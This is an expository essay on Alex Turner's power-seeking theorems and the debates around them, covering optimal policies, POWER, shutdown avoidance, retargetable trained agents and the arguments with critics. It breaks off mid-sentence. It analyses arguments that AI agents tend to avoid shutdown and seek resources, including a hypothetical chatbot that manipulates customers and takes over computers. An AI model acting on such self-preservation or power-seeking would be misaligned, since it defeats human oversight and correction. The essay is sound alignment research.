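# Alex Turner's reassessment of how far the power-seeking theorems apply

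## What the power-seeking theorems say and assume (2019 to 2021)

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about which behaviour best serves a goal, considered across very many possible goals. Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, developed them with several co-authors between 2019 and 2021. Roughly, in many decision problems the best behaviour for most goals keeps the agent running and its options open. The theorems gave a formal basis to an older worry that advanced AI systems would resist human control. Critics objected that the results depend on how an analyst chooses to represent the problem, and Turner rejected that objection in 2021. His own regrets, from 2022 on, concern the difference between optimal behaviour and the behaviour of the AI systems that training produces.

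### The informal claim

The worry that AI systems would seek power predates the theorems by more than a decade. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including self-protection and acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, recast the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal that extends into the future can keep working towards it if the agent survives, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own existence.

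Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's thesis: that power would help with many goals, and that many agents will in fact pursue it. The theorems bear directly on the first claim, but reaching the second from there requires further assumptions about what kind of agent is acting.

Not everyone accepted even the informal version. In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued publicly that artificial intelligence never had to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Turner was already looking for a proof, prompted by a puzzle from a different project. Turner had designed a method that penalises an AI system for changing its ability to achieve a set of side goals, and the method worked even when those goals were random. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Turner recalled having no idea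 why, and studying very small decision problems to find out. Turner also said that good philosophical arguments often gloss over steps, and that a formal chain of reasoning would show exactly where the risk comes from and where one might break that chain. Looking for a proof could also have shown that the claim was false, as it is under some narrow conditions.

### States, rewards and POWER

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward signals. An MDP has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, and a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In the video game Pac-Man, a state is a game screen and an action is a press of the controls. Without a reward function, these three components form a *rewardless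 MDP*. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state and represents the goal. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible total of discounted rewards. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is that total when starting from state $s$.

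Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (the optimal-policy paper, for short), hold the rewardless MDP fixed and let the reward function vary. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, over many goals:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[V^*_R(s,\gamma)]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[R(s)]\Big)\times\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

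$\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward of the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. A constant reward $r$ from the next step onwards adds up to $r\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and multiplying by the fraction at the end, $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, gives back $r$. Without this fraction, the quantity would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

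Turner illustrates the theorems with a small graph. From state 1, the agent can go down to state 3, which is terminal, meaning the agent stays there for good. Or it can go right to state 2. From state 2, it can enter terminal state 4 or move on to state 5, which leads to two more terminal states. So "down" leads to one terminal state and "right" to three. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. With a discount rate near 1, rewards along the way hardly matter, and the optimal policy heads for the terminal state with the highest reward. Each of the four is equally likely to be that state, so "right" is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions. With a discount rate near 0, only the next state's reward matters, so the agent just compares states 2 and 3, and "right" is optimal for half of reward functions.

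POWER follows the same pattern. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the highest of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. State 3 offers no choice and has POWER 1/2 at every discount rate. State 2 offers the best of three, and its POWER approaches 3/4 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. (This 3/4 is an average reward, a different quantity from the share of reward functions that favour "right".)

The paper's title is not a tautology, even though POWER is defined in terms of optimal value, because a move that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. In the AXRP interview, Turner gives the everyday example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Spending a step on an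 upgrade that adds the missing spot would increase the person's power, but for nearly every destination it is better to go there directly.

### What "most" means

Nobody chooses an AI system's goal by drawing a random number for every state, so a theorem that depends on independent, identically distributed rewards has limited reach. The early versions of the paper did depend on them. The 2021 version replaces that assumption with a count over *orbits*. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions one can get from it by permuting which state receives which reward. Distributions over reward functions have orbits in the same way, and a single reward function is a special case. For two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$, such as the POWER of two states, $f_1 \geq_{\text{most}} f_2$ means that for every distribution $\mathcal{D}$ under consideration

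$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}): f_1(\mathcal{D}')>f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|\;\geq\;\big|\{\mathcal{D}'\in\text{orbit}(\mathcal{D}): f_1(\mathcal{D}')<f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

The members of the orbit vote, in the paper's own analogy, and $f_1$ never loses.

A reward function that gives the seven states of Turner's graph seven different rewards has an orbit of 7! = 5,040 members, one for each way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If only long-run average reward matters, "right" is optimal for 3,780 of them and "down" for 1,260, whatever the seven rewards are. This is a much stronger statement than one about random goals because it holds inside every orbit separately, so shuffling the rewards never leaves "down" ahead.

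The drawback is that every member of an orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others, and in their discussion that designers usually try to write down a good reward function. Thorstad objects more strongly that an agent maximises its own values, not permutations of them, so counting permutations gives little direct information about what that agent will do. The count can be used as a forecast only if the process that produces goals spreads them roughly evenly over each orbit, and the theorems do not show whether it does.

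### The two main results

The proofs rely on swapping rewards between states. Suppose "down" is strictly optimal in the seven-state graph when only average reward matters, which means state 3 has the highest reward of the four terminal states. Exchanging the rewards of states 3 and 4 gives state 4 the highest reward and makes "right" strictly optimal. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so each one that makes "down" optimal has its own match that makes "right" optimal. The reverse does not hold, because a reward function that gives state 6 the highest reward makes "right" optimal both before and after the exchange.

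The swap works because the larger set of options *contains a copy* of the smaller one. This means that some relabelling, which exchanges pairs of states and leaves the rest alone, maps every option in the smaller set to an option in the larger. The two main results apply this condition to different kinds of option.

Proposition 6.9 covers every discount rate. Its options are whole courses of action, which the paper records as visit distributions, that is, discounted counts of how often a policy visits each state. Write $F_a$ for the visit distributions available after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F_{a'}$ for those available after $a'$. Suppose $F_a$ contains a copy of $F_{a'}$. If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for all $\gamma\in[0,1]$

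$$\mathbb{E}_{s_a\sim T(s,a)}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_a,\gamma)\big]\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{a'}\sim T(s,a')}\big[\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_{a'},\gamma)\big].$$

And if the only way from $s$ into the regions behind the two actions is to take one of them (or an equivalent action), then

$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a',\gamma),$$

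where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a,\gamma)$ is the probability that $a$ is optimal in $s$. In words, keeping strictly more options open tends both to bring more POWER and to be optimal. Turner's example for AXRP is a person about to go shopping who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. Everything possible after the insult is also possible after the request, and the request leaves a lift available too.

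In the same interview Turner called the copy condition delicate, and the seven-state graph shows why. The graph does not meet the condition in Proposition 6.9. "Down" puts the agent in its final state after one step, while "right" always passes through state 2 first, so no relabelling turns one into the other. Without the condition, the proposition's conclusion can fail too. Suppose the seven rewards are 0, 0.999, 0.999999 and so on, each a thousand times closer to 1 than the one before, and $\gamma=1/2$. Passing through a single poor state then loses more reward than a better final state can make up. "Right" wins only if state 2 and the path beyond it both beat state 3, which happens in 2,016 of the 5,040 permutations. "Down" wins the other 3,024, even though it leads to only one terminal state and "right" leads to three.

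Theorem 6.13 avoids the difficulty by ignoring everything that happens on the way. It concerns policies that maximise average reward per step, the limiting case $\gamma=1$, and its options are recurrent state distributions (RSDs): the share of time a policy spends in each state in the long run. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of RSDs that the agent can reach from $s$. If $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and the remaining RSDs that could be uniquely best share no states with either set, then

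$$\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D,\text{average})\;\geq_{\text{most}}\;\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}(D',\text{average}).$$

Average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set of long-run outcomes. The seven-state graph easily meets the theorem's condition, with terminal states 4, 6 and 7 on one side and 3 on the other. The theorem concerns average-optimal policies, so the common description of it as a result about discount rates near 1 is slightly loose. POWER varies continuously with $\gamma$, so the claims about seeking POWER also hold at rates close enough to 1, but Turner and colleagues left the matching claim about optimality to future work.

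"Most" means only that, in every orbit, the larger set is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the smaller set. Turner found a sharper bound in the summer of 2021. If the larger set contains $n$ separate copies of the smaller, it is optimal for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions in every orbit. For the seven-state graph, this bound is again 3/4.

The paper's result about shutdown follows from Corollary 6.14, under which average-optimal policies tend not to settle in any one particular state that loops back to itself. Many models represent shutdown as a state of this kind with no way out, so in those models optimal policies tend to avoid it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them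 resemble the game's real score. But this depends on what the screen shows. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked what happens if every game ends on the same blank "game over" message, and Turner agreed that average-optimal policies would then have no particular tendency to stay alive. This kind of dependence prompted the charge that the analyst's choice of model determines the answer.

To challenge the counting argument, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of all the agent's other options, and by the same theorems most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad argues that either the danger is easy to fix or a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, in which case the number of states was never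 a good guide to behaviour. The second possibility seems to me more damaging.

### Assumptions and stated limits

Both results assume a finite set of states, an agent that observes the whole state, and transitions that depend only on the current state and action. In realistic tasks, the agent usually can't observe the whole state. Turner suspected that small departures from exact symmetry would weaken the conclusions only slightly, but the 2021 paper does not prove this.

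The theorems depend heavily on the assumption that rewards attach to states. Turner told AXRP that if a utility function can instead depend on the agent's entire history of actions and observations, the power-seeking tendency disappears in deterministic environments, because each action is optimal for as many utility functions as any other. Designers also tend to build rewards from a few features, such as speed or distance, and a permuted version of such a reward may not be expressible in those features.

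Optimality is the assumption that matters most for Turner's later change of mind. Turner and colleagues warned that learned policies are rarely optimal, but they expected their main conclusions to generalise, and Turner was already working on an extension beyond optimal agents. They also stated that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. They conjectured that optimal policies with $\gamma$ near 1 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they had no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

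Turner was equally careful in the AXRP interview, where he said that the paper alone should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world AI risk. He made bolder claims eight months later in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022). There he presented the theorems as giving reasonably broad conditions for instrumental convergence, and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

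## The 2021 post: does the model depend on the analyst?

The theorems compare sets of options by size, and the size of a set depends on how finely someone divides the world into states. Several critics told Turner that the analyst chooses this division and therefore chooses the conclusion. Turner replied in May 2021 with a short post on the forum LessWrong, which led to a much longer discussion in the comments.

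### The objection

The commenter ofer illustrated the objection with a student who writes up every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the analyst includes the blog's text in the state, two different sequences of actions can never lead to the same state, because the blog entries differ, so a graph with loops and merging paths becomes a tree. If the student always has the same number of actions to choose from, every branch of the tree has the same shape, and POWER (the average optimal value over many goals) is equal in all states when rewards are independent draws. In a tree that ends after a fixed number of steps, POWER is equal only among states at the same depth, but that is enough for the objection because an agent always chooses between states at the same depth.

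A simpler version uses the seven-state graph, where "down" leads to one terminal state and "right" to three. Perhaps the single state below is really $k$ states that happen to look alike to people. With a discount rate near 1 and independent rewards, each of the $k+3$ terminal states is equally likely to be the best, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{"down" is optimal})=\frac{k}{k+3}.$$

This fraction is 1/4 for $k=1$, 1/2 for $k=3$ and 0.999997 for $k=1{,}000{,}000$, so an analyst who is free to pick $k$ can pick the answer. Counting over orbits (all the ways of shuffling one set of rewards among the states) doesn't remove this dependence on $k$, because the same fractions hold inside every orbit whose rewards all differ.

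The formula does assume that the agent can choose which of the $k$ states it ends up in, so applying it to a million hidden states means assuming that the agent can choose among all of them. If the state is picked uniformly at random instead, "down" is worth the average of $k$ rewards, which approaches 1/2 as $k$ grows if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. For large $k$, "down" then beats the other three only when all three are below about 1/2, which happens about one time in eight. Extra states that the agent can't choose between therefore make "down" less attractive than a single state would.

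### Turner's answer

In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner (2021) says he once believed the objection and now calls it wrong. His argument starts from how engineers build an agent. A policy takes in observations and outputs actions, so the engineers have to choose a format for both. The state encoding might be the set of possible camera images or Pac-Man screens. The action encoding might be the numbers 1 to 10, which are sent to a robot's motors or to the computer running the game. The two encodings form the agent's interface with its environment.

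Once the encodings are fixed, the real dynamics determine the rest of the rewardless MDP, provided that what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now. Turner sets aside hardware failures and stray gamma rays as too rare to model, and he thinks the same point holds when the agent sees only part of the state.

Turner applies this to Pac-Man. An objector might say that the "game over" screen after a collision with the red ghost is really 5 googolplex different terminal states. Turner grants that if this were true, optimal policies would tend to die at once, since dying would open up so many choices. But it is a factual claim about the format in which the agent receives the game, and it is false. It also implies that a designer could write reward functions that distinguish all those endings. A screen of 100,000 pixels in 256 colours can show only about $10^{240{,}824}$ different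 pictures, far fewer than a googolplex, which is $10^{10^{100}}$. An analyst may be unsure which encoding an agent has, but that is ordinary uncertainty about a fact.

In the comments Turner turned the argument into a recipe for making predictions:

1. Take the underlying environment, assumed to be Markovian (what happens next depends only on the present state and action).
2. Consider the different state and action encodings that designers might give the agent.
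3. For each encoding, fix a distribution over the reward functions that the agent might receive.
4. Work out what the theorems predict.

So anyone who says that "the MDP has a different model" must either dispute the dynamics in step 1 or predict a different encoding in step 2. Turner found it plausible that the choice of encoding rarely changes the prediction much in practice, but he said he was not yet claiming this.

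The recipe handles the duplicated "down" state but not Dreamland, the large network of harmless states that Thorstad puts in place of shutdown. Thorstad proposes giving the agent a different environment, which changes step 1, rather than redescribing a fixed one. His suggestion that a sophisticated agent would value all those states alike is a claim about step 3, which is also where the dispute with ofer ended up.

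### Who chooses the interface?

The first commenter to reply, whom Turner calls Adam, was apparently Adam Shimi, who joined a later debate about the same paper. Adam agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning. He argued that if the interface determines the model, then the subjective part is choosing the interface. For example, an interface could give Pac-Man just three states: the start, the red ghost, and "live happily ever after". Meeting the ghost and avoiding it would then each lead to one ending, so avoiding it would no longer count as seeking power.

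Shimi didn't think every model was acceptable. Designers want their agents to perform well, which favors more states and rules out his three-state game, but they also want models small enough to handle, which rules out ofer's blog. He expected conclusions about power to be mostly similar across the reasonable models in between.

Turner replied that he did not need a single correct encoding, because the question was about the agents that people actually build. This seems right, if incomplete. A designer chooses the architecture, but after that it is a fact about the machine, and two analysts who disagree about it can inspect the machine. Shimi also worried that checking a claim such as "5 googolplex" would mean running optimal agents, which could be catastrophic. Turner answered that nobody has to run them, because the dynamics and the encodings already determine whether the claim is true.

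Turner's own conditions handle Shimi's example better than they handle ofer's. Shimi's example merges all the living states of Pac-Man into one, which breaks the Markov condition because whether the ghost catches the player next depends on positions that the merged state leaves out. Ofer's example adds a record of past actions, which keeps the model Markovian because the next state still depends only on the present state and action. The Markov condition therefore limits how much detail an encoding can leave out, but not how much it can add.

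### Chatbots, action logs and reversible physics

Ofer accepted that when an agent can lose its influence over the environment, POWER will generally correlate with keeping that influence. The question was how many real problems have this feature. Ofer's example was a sales chatbot, where each episode is one exchange with a customer and the state is all the text so far. If the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser, the chatbot always has another move, and POWER is constant.

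Turner agreed but saw no problem, because in that environment no behaviour helps with most goals. Ofer objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, take over computers and stop anyone from interfering, all to increase the customer's payments. Turner answered that this describes what one reward function favours, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. More capability doesn't change how many reward functions favour such behaviour, since nothing is more capable than an optimal policy.

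The two had partly misunderstood each other, and ofer accepted responsibility for an unclear first comment. Ofer had in mind a state that records the position of every atom in an Earth-like world, where the chatbot's words appear as if by magic. People in that world could interfere. For instance, a bank could notice fraudulent payments and shut down the system making them. Turner replied that if the agent can always produce another string, and every sequence of strings leads to a different state, the graph is still a regular tree, however much the attached world resembles ours. He called this a "knock-down argument". It is correct as a claim about counting reward functions over those states.

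Ofer then generalised the example to any environment with an added action logger, a device that records every action and affects nothing else. Adding the logger turns the graph into a regular tree, and the theorems no longer show any tendency. Ofer argued that it makes no sense for an irrelevant recording device to abolish instrumental convergence.

Suppose the agent in the seven-state graph has two buttons, and a log records its first three presses. If the first press is "down", the other two change only the log, so there are four possible endings, all in state 3. If the first press is "right", the second leads to state 4 or state 5. The third press changes only the log in state 4, giving two endings, but selects state 6 or state 7 from state 5, giving two more. "Right" therefore also has four endings. If every ending can have its own reward, "right" is optimal for 1/2 of reward functions,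 down from 3/4 without the log. But if rewards don't depend on the log, all four endings in state 3 have the same reward, as do both endings in state 4, and "right" is again optimal for 3/4.

Turner made the same point in general terms in his reply. A distribution of goals over the original states keeps its tendencies when the log is added, because none of those goals refers to the log, but a distribution of goals over every combination of world and log has no such tendencies. He therefore accepted that instrumental convergence disappears for most goals over the enlarged states, a conclusion ofer had found absurd.

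He also thought the logger was peculiar because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent. An ordinary security camera would not, so with a camera the usual arguments for staying alive would still apply. Ofer answered that the agent need not be dead. Its robot body could be shut in a small box where its movements left a record but affected nothing outside. Nor does the log require a device. In a deterministic world where each state has only one possible past, the present state determines the agent's past actions (except where two actions would have had exactly the same effect), so a complete description of the world already contains an action log.

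No real agent observes every atom, so Turner could fairly reply that nobody will build that encoding. But the theorems assume that the agent sees the full state, and an agent that sees the world through a camera doesn't. For a world like ours, an encoding detailed enough to be exactly Markovian may also record the agent's actions, and then the tendency vanishes unless the goals don't depend on that record. Coarser encodings restore the tendency but satisfy the theorems' assumptions only approximately. Neither Turner nor ofer worked out how good the approximation is.

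### Which goals count

Both sides agreed on what POWER does in a regular tree. By this point their disagreement had shifted from states to which reward functions to count.

Turner argued that rewards over histories should be treated separately because they are extremely flexible. For any sequence of actions, a designer can write a reward function that gives 1 if the log begins with that sequence and 0 otherwise. He quoted an argument by Rohin Shah, a co-author of the optimal-policy paper, that any behaviour maximises some utility function of this kind, even that of a robot that constantly twitches. Turner then challenged ofer to write a reward function for Pac-Man that depends only on the state of the world and makes a far-sighted optimal player start by circling the level anticlockwise. Such functions provably exist, but they are much harder to specify than rewards over histories.

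Ofer wanted to weight reward functions by how likely people are to meet an AI system that pursues them, which should give simple ones more weight. Most reward functions that depend on the log are extremely complicated. With $n$ two-way choices there are $2^n$ possible logs, and an arbitrary reward function has to assign a value to each, so specifying one for 30 choices takes more than a billion bits. On this view, a log that makes up a tiny part of the world should hardly affect what most plausible goals favour.

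Turner wasn't convinced that simplicity would have this effect, because many reward functions that use the log are simple too. A rough calculation suggests that each of them was partly right. Suppose each extra bit of description halves a goal's weight. A goal of the form "begin with this exact sequence of $n$ presses" takes about $c+n$ bits, where $c$ covers everything except the sequence, so its weight is $2^{-(c+n)}$. There are $2^n$ such goals, so their combined weight is $2^{-c}$ however long the sequence is. As Turner suspected, these goals still count under a simplicity weighting. But they are spread evenly over the possible first moves, so they dilute any tendency among the remaining goals without reversing it. The calculation doesn't show whether the remaining goals, weighted by simplicity, favour survival or resources.

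Early in the exchange, Turner doubted that a preference for simple goals would produce instrumental convergence in the chatbot's environment. Later he wrote that the goals people might give an agent are "generally very structured", so we should still expect convergence in practice, perhaps because of a simplicity prior. Anyone who wanted to reason formally about such a prior could put it into the definition of POWER, but this gives up much of what made the theorems attractive, since a simplicity prior is a reason not to count every member of an orbit equally.

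### When most goals give up POWER

Ofer also found a case in which immediately leaving the state with the most POWER is optimal for most goals. A later version of the example uses a car on a one-way street. The car can stay where it is or drive on to the next spot, but it can't go back, and the last spot represents shutdown. Staying put keeps more options open. But with five spots, independent rewards and a discount rate near 1, driving on from the first spot is optimal for 4/5 of reward functions, because the best spot is probably further along. The shares at the next three spots are 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2.

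This contradicted the claim, in the version of the paper ofer had read, that taking actions that allow strictly more control over the future is "always robustly instrumental". Turner conceded that he had worded it poorly and apologised for arguing from a much broader version of the paper that was not yet public. In the published abstract, Turner and colleagues claim only that "certain environmental symmetries" are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power.

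Turner explained that the street lacks the right kind of symmetry because the places the car can end up after driving on are also open to it if it waits. The result about long-run outcomes needs two sets of endings that don't overlap. The first four spots and the last one meet that condition, so the theorem applies, and only one reward function in five has the car finish at the last spot. Under most goals, then, the car does avoid shutdown in the long run, even though at most spots its best move is the one that reduces POWER.

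In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds a related limit in a more abstract framework. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal, power included, can rank all the options an agent might face. Where power doesn't rank the options, knowing that agents tend to seek it doesn't help predict what they will do. Tarsney expects results about power-seeking to predict more when an agent has the chance to gain absolute or nearly absolute power, which the one-way street doesn't offer.

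### The argument over the paper's title

The debate resumed in June 2021 under Turner's follow-up post, "Environmental Structure Can Cause Instrumental Convergence". By then Ofer had probably spent more than 40 hours on the paper. Ofer thought its title could give readers the impression that it proves a core argument for existential risk from AI, and that people should not cite it as a formal proof of such an argument. Ofer had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions but found no simple description of the environments the main claim covers and no argument for why they matter. The paper also dealt only with self-preservation. An early version had included a theorem about acquiring resources, but the current version had only a conjecture.

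Turner disagreed strongly with nearly all of this. He pointed to the paper's caveats about partial observability and learned policies, and said he had hedged more carefully than most other work he could recall. He thought the advice about citation had been useful a year earlier, when the paper was very different. He still agreed with it, but no longer thought anyone needed to hear it. He did accept that the paper should better explain when its theorems apply, and that it had left out the general principle about non-overlapping endings.

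Ofer's most damaging example was a Pac-Man game in which at least one ghost moves at random. Being caught always leads to the same ending, but no way of staying alive guarantees a particular ending, because the ghosts' final positions are part of the state. The options after survival therefore contain no copy of the option of dying, and the theorem about avoiding shutdown doesn't apply. Optimal players may still avoid the ghosts, but the paper has no proof for a case like this, where the symmetry is inexact. Most real environments involve some randomness, so ofer had good reason to want the conditions stated more prominently. A title that states no conditions makes the misreading ofer feared more likely.

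### The inputs that remain open

The 2021 post establishes its main point. Once someone has specified the encoding, the dynamics and the distribution of rewards, the tendencies of optimal policies follow mathematically, and an analyst cannot change them by redrawing the graph. The charge of subjectivity is therefore wrong if taken literally. The remaining questions are empirical, and their answers can differ from one agent to the next.

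Language-model agents are a good example. They typically work from a running transcript that includes their own earlier outputs, so their observations contain something close to ofer's action log. The theorems predict little about these agents if one counts every possible reward over transcripts, but a tendency to keep options open may return if one counts only rewards that depend on what happens in the world. One can't choose between these counts from the encoding alone, because the choice depends on which goals training produces, and Turner's recipe takes those goals as an input.

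The recipe also assumes that the agent pursues its reward function optimally, which the alignment researcher Richard Ngo later challenged. Turner touched on this problem in the chatbot exchange, remarking that learned policies probably depend more on the representation and the training process than optimal policies do.

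## From optimal policies to trained agents

Turner's 2021 recipe for making predictions still assumed an agent that pursues its reward function optimally, which trained systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) tried to drop that assumption. The proofs about optimal policies swap two rewards and check that the agent's choice changes. Such a swap also changes the choices made by many suboptimal decision procedures.

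### Retargetability

A decision procedure takes a parameter setting $\theta$ and picks an outcome in a set $A$ with probability $f(A\mid\theta)$. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function used in training, or just a number. The procedure is *retargetable* from $A$ to $B$ if, whenever a setting makes $A$ more likely than $B$, some permutation of that setting makes $B$ more likely than $A$.

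Formally, let $\Theta$ be the set of allowed settings. The procedure is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if, for each orbit, one can choose permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every setting $\theta^A$ in the orbit that favours $A$:

1. Each permutation reverses the preference, so $f(B\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta^A)>f(A\mid\phi_i\cdot\theta^A)$.
2. Each permuted setting $\phi_i\cdot\theta^A$ is still in $\Theta$.
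3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different settings that favour $A$.

Each setting that favours $A$ then has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two settings share a partner. So in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings favour $B$ as favour $A$. Turner and Tadepalli write this as $f(B\mid\theta)\geq^n_{\text{most}}f(A\mid\theta)$.

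Suppose $A$ contains one outcome, $a$, and $B$ contains three: $b$, $c$ and $d$. The utilities 10, 5, 2 and 0 can be assigned to them in 24 ways. An agent that maximises utility picks $a$ in the six assignments where $a$ has utility 10. In each of these, swapping $a$'s utility with that of $b$, $c$ or $d$ makes the agent pick that outcome instead. These swaps give 18 different assignments, so the agent is 3-retargetable and picks from $B$ in 3/4 of the orbit.

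The same 24 settings also illustrate other procedures. A *satisficer* picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent picks an outcome of utility $u$ with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where a higher temperature $T$ makes its choices more random.

| Procedure | Settings favouring $A$ | Ties | Settings favouring $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility maximiser | 6 | 0 | 18 |
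| Utility minimiser | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Satisficer, threshold 5 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Boltzmann-rational, $T=1$ | 6 | 0 | 18 |
| Boltzmann-rational, $T=100$ | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Random choice of outcome | 0 | 0 | 24 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$. It doesn't cover a procedure that always picks $a$. Turner also excluded imitation learning, because changing a utility function doesn't change the behavior of a system that copies demonstrations.

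These procedures choose among outcomes rather than actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. A Pac-Man player who presses random buttons soon dies, while one who picks a random ending and knows how to reach it usually has to survive first. The theorem no longer requires the agent to want the best outcome, but these examples still assume that it can bring about whichever outcome it picks.

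### The argument from Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli then apply the idea to learning in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that the game was long a standard test of exploration.

The analysis begins with the first move, where the player has five actions. A simple algorithm that tries them and learns which gives the most reward is 4-retargetable away from "down", so in every orbit it tends to choose one of the other four. If every first move except "down" were fatal, the same algorithm would tend to die. The theorem implies a tendency to survive only if changing the parameters redirects the agent between final outcomes, not just between first moves.

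The final outcome is the screen the player sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. If $n$ is the number of possible screens outside the room divided by the number inside, rounded down, an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen leaves the room for at least $n$ times as many reward functions as it stays for.

Actual training can't search every path, so the last step uses a simpler reward that adds up points for the items the player holds at the end. Its only parameters are the point values of the four kinds of item. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of item values can make it seek items elsewhere. A better algorithm might also explore three rooms to the right, where there is a sword. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room with the key, the key must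 be worth more than the sword. Training with the two values swapped then produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, which solved the game, to be more retargetable still, and they speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable.

This argument assumes that reward depends only on the items held at the end and that each type of item has a different positive value. It also assumes that training reliably finds the most valuable collection the agent knows how to reach, which makes the agent close to optimal again within the explored part of the game. Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to the real world by adding two claims they acknowledge are speculative: that very capable agents may pursue goals represented inside them, and that different reward functions would instil different goals. They need both claims to conclude that sufficiently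 advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power over the world.

### A majority that runs in a circle

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, found a technical problem with the relation $\geq^n_{\text{most}}$. Let the rows of this matrix be three options and the columns three parameter settings that form a single orbit, with each entry giving $f$ for that option and setting:

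$$V=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\3&1&2\\2&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Option 1 beats option 2 in the second and third columns, option 2 beats option 3 in the first and third, and option 3 beats option 1 in the first and second. Each option therefore beats the next by two to one, and the relation is circular, as majority votes between three candidates sometimes are. Requiring retargetability doesn't help, because the function is 2-retargetable at every step of the circle.

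Boltzmann rationality, a standard decision procedure, produces the same circle if the agent's only possible goals are the three columns, read as utilities. If all six orderings of the utilities 1, 2 and 3 are possible, each pair of options ties instead.

The theorem itself survives, since it compares only two sets at a time. But nobody can safely chain such comparisons together, or read the relation as a ranking that most settings share. The commenter proposed comparing totals instead of counting votes. For each orbit, one adds up $f$ over the settings where the two options differ, and requires

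$$\sum_{\theta'} f(B\mid\theta')\;\geq\;n\sum_{\theta'} f(A\mid\theta').$$

Every row of $V$ adds up to 6, so the circle becomes a three-way tie. In general this relation has no cycles among unequal options, but it needs a stronger form of retargetability, in which the permutation must put $B$ ahead by at least as much as $A$ led before. When $f$ takes only the values 0 and 1, as when it records whether an option is optimal, adding and counting give the same answer, so results of that kind never had the problem. Turner called the proposal a nice contribution, agreed with the parts he could check in about ten minutes, and suggested that the commenter write it up as a full post.

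### From counts to probabilities

Even with this repair, the theorem counts settings and does not give their probabilities. In the four-outcome example, 18 settings favour $B$ and six favour $A$. Suppose that designers and training together make each setting that favours $A$ $w$ times as likely as each one that favours $B$. Then

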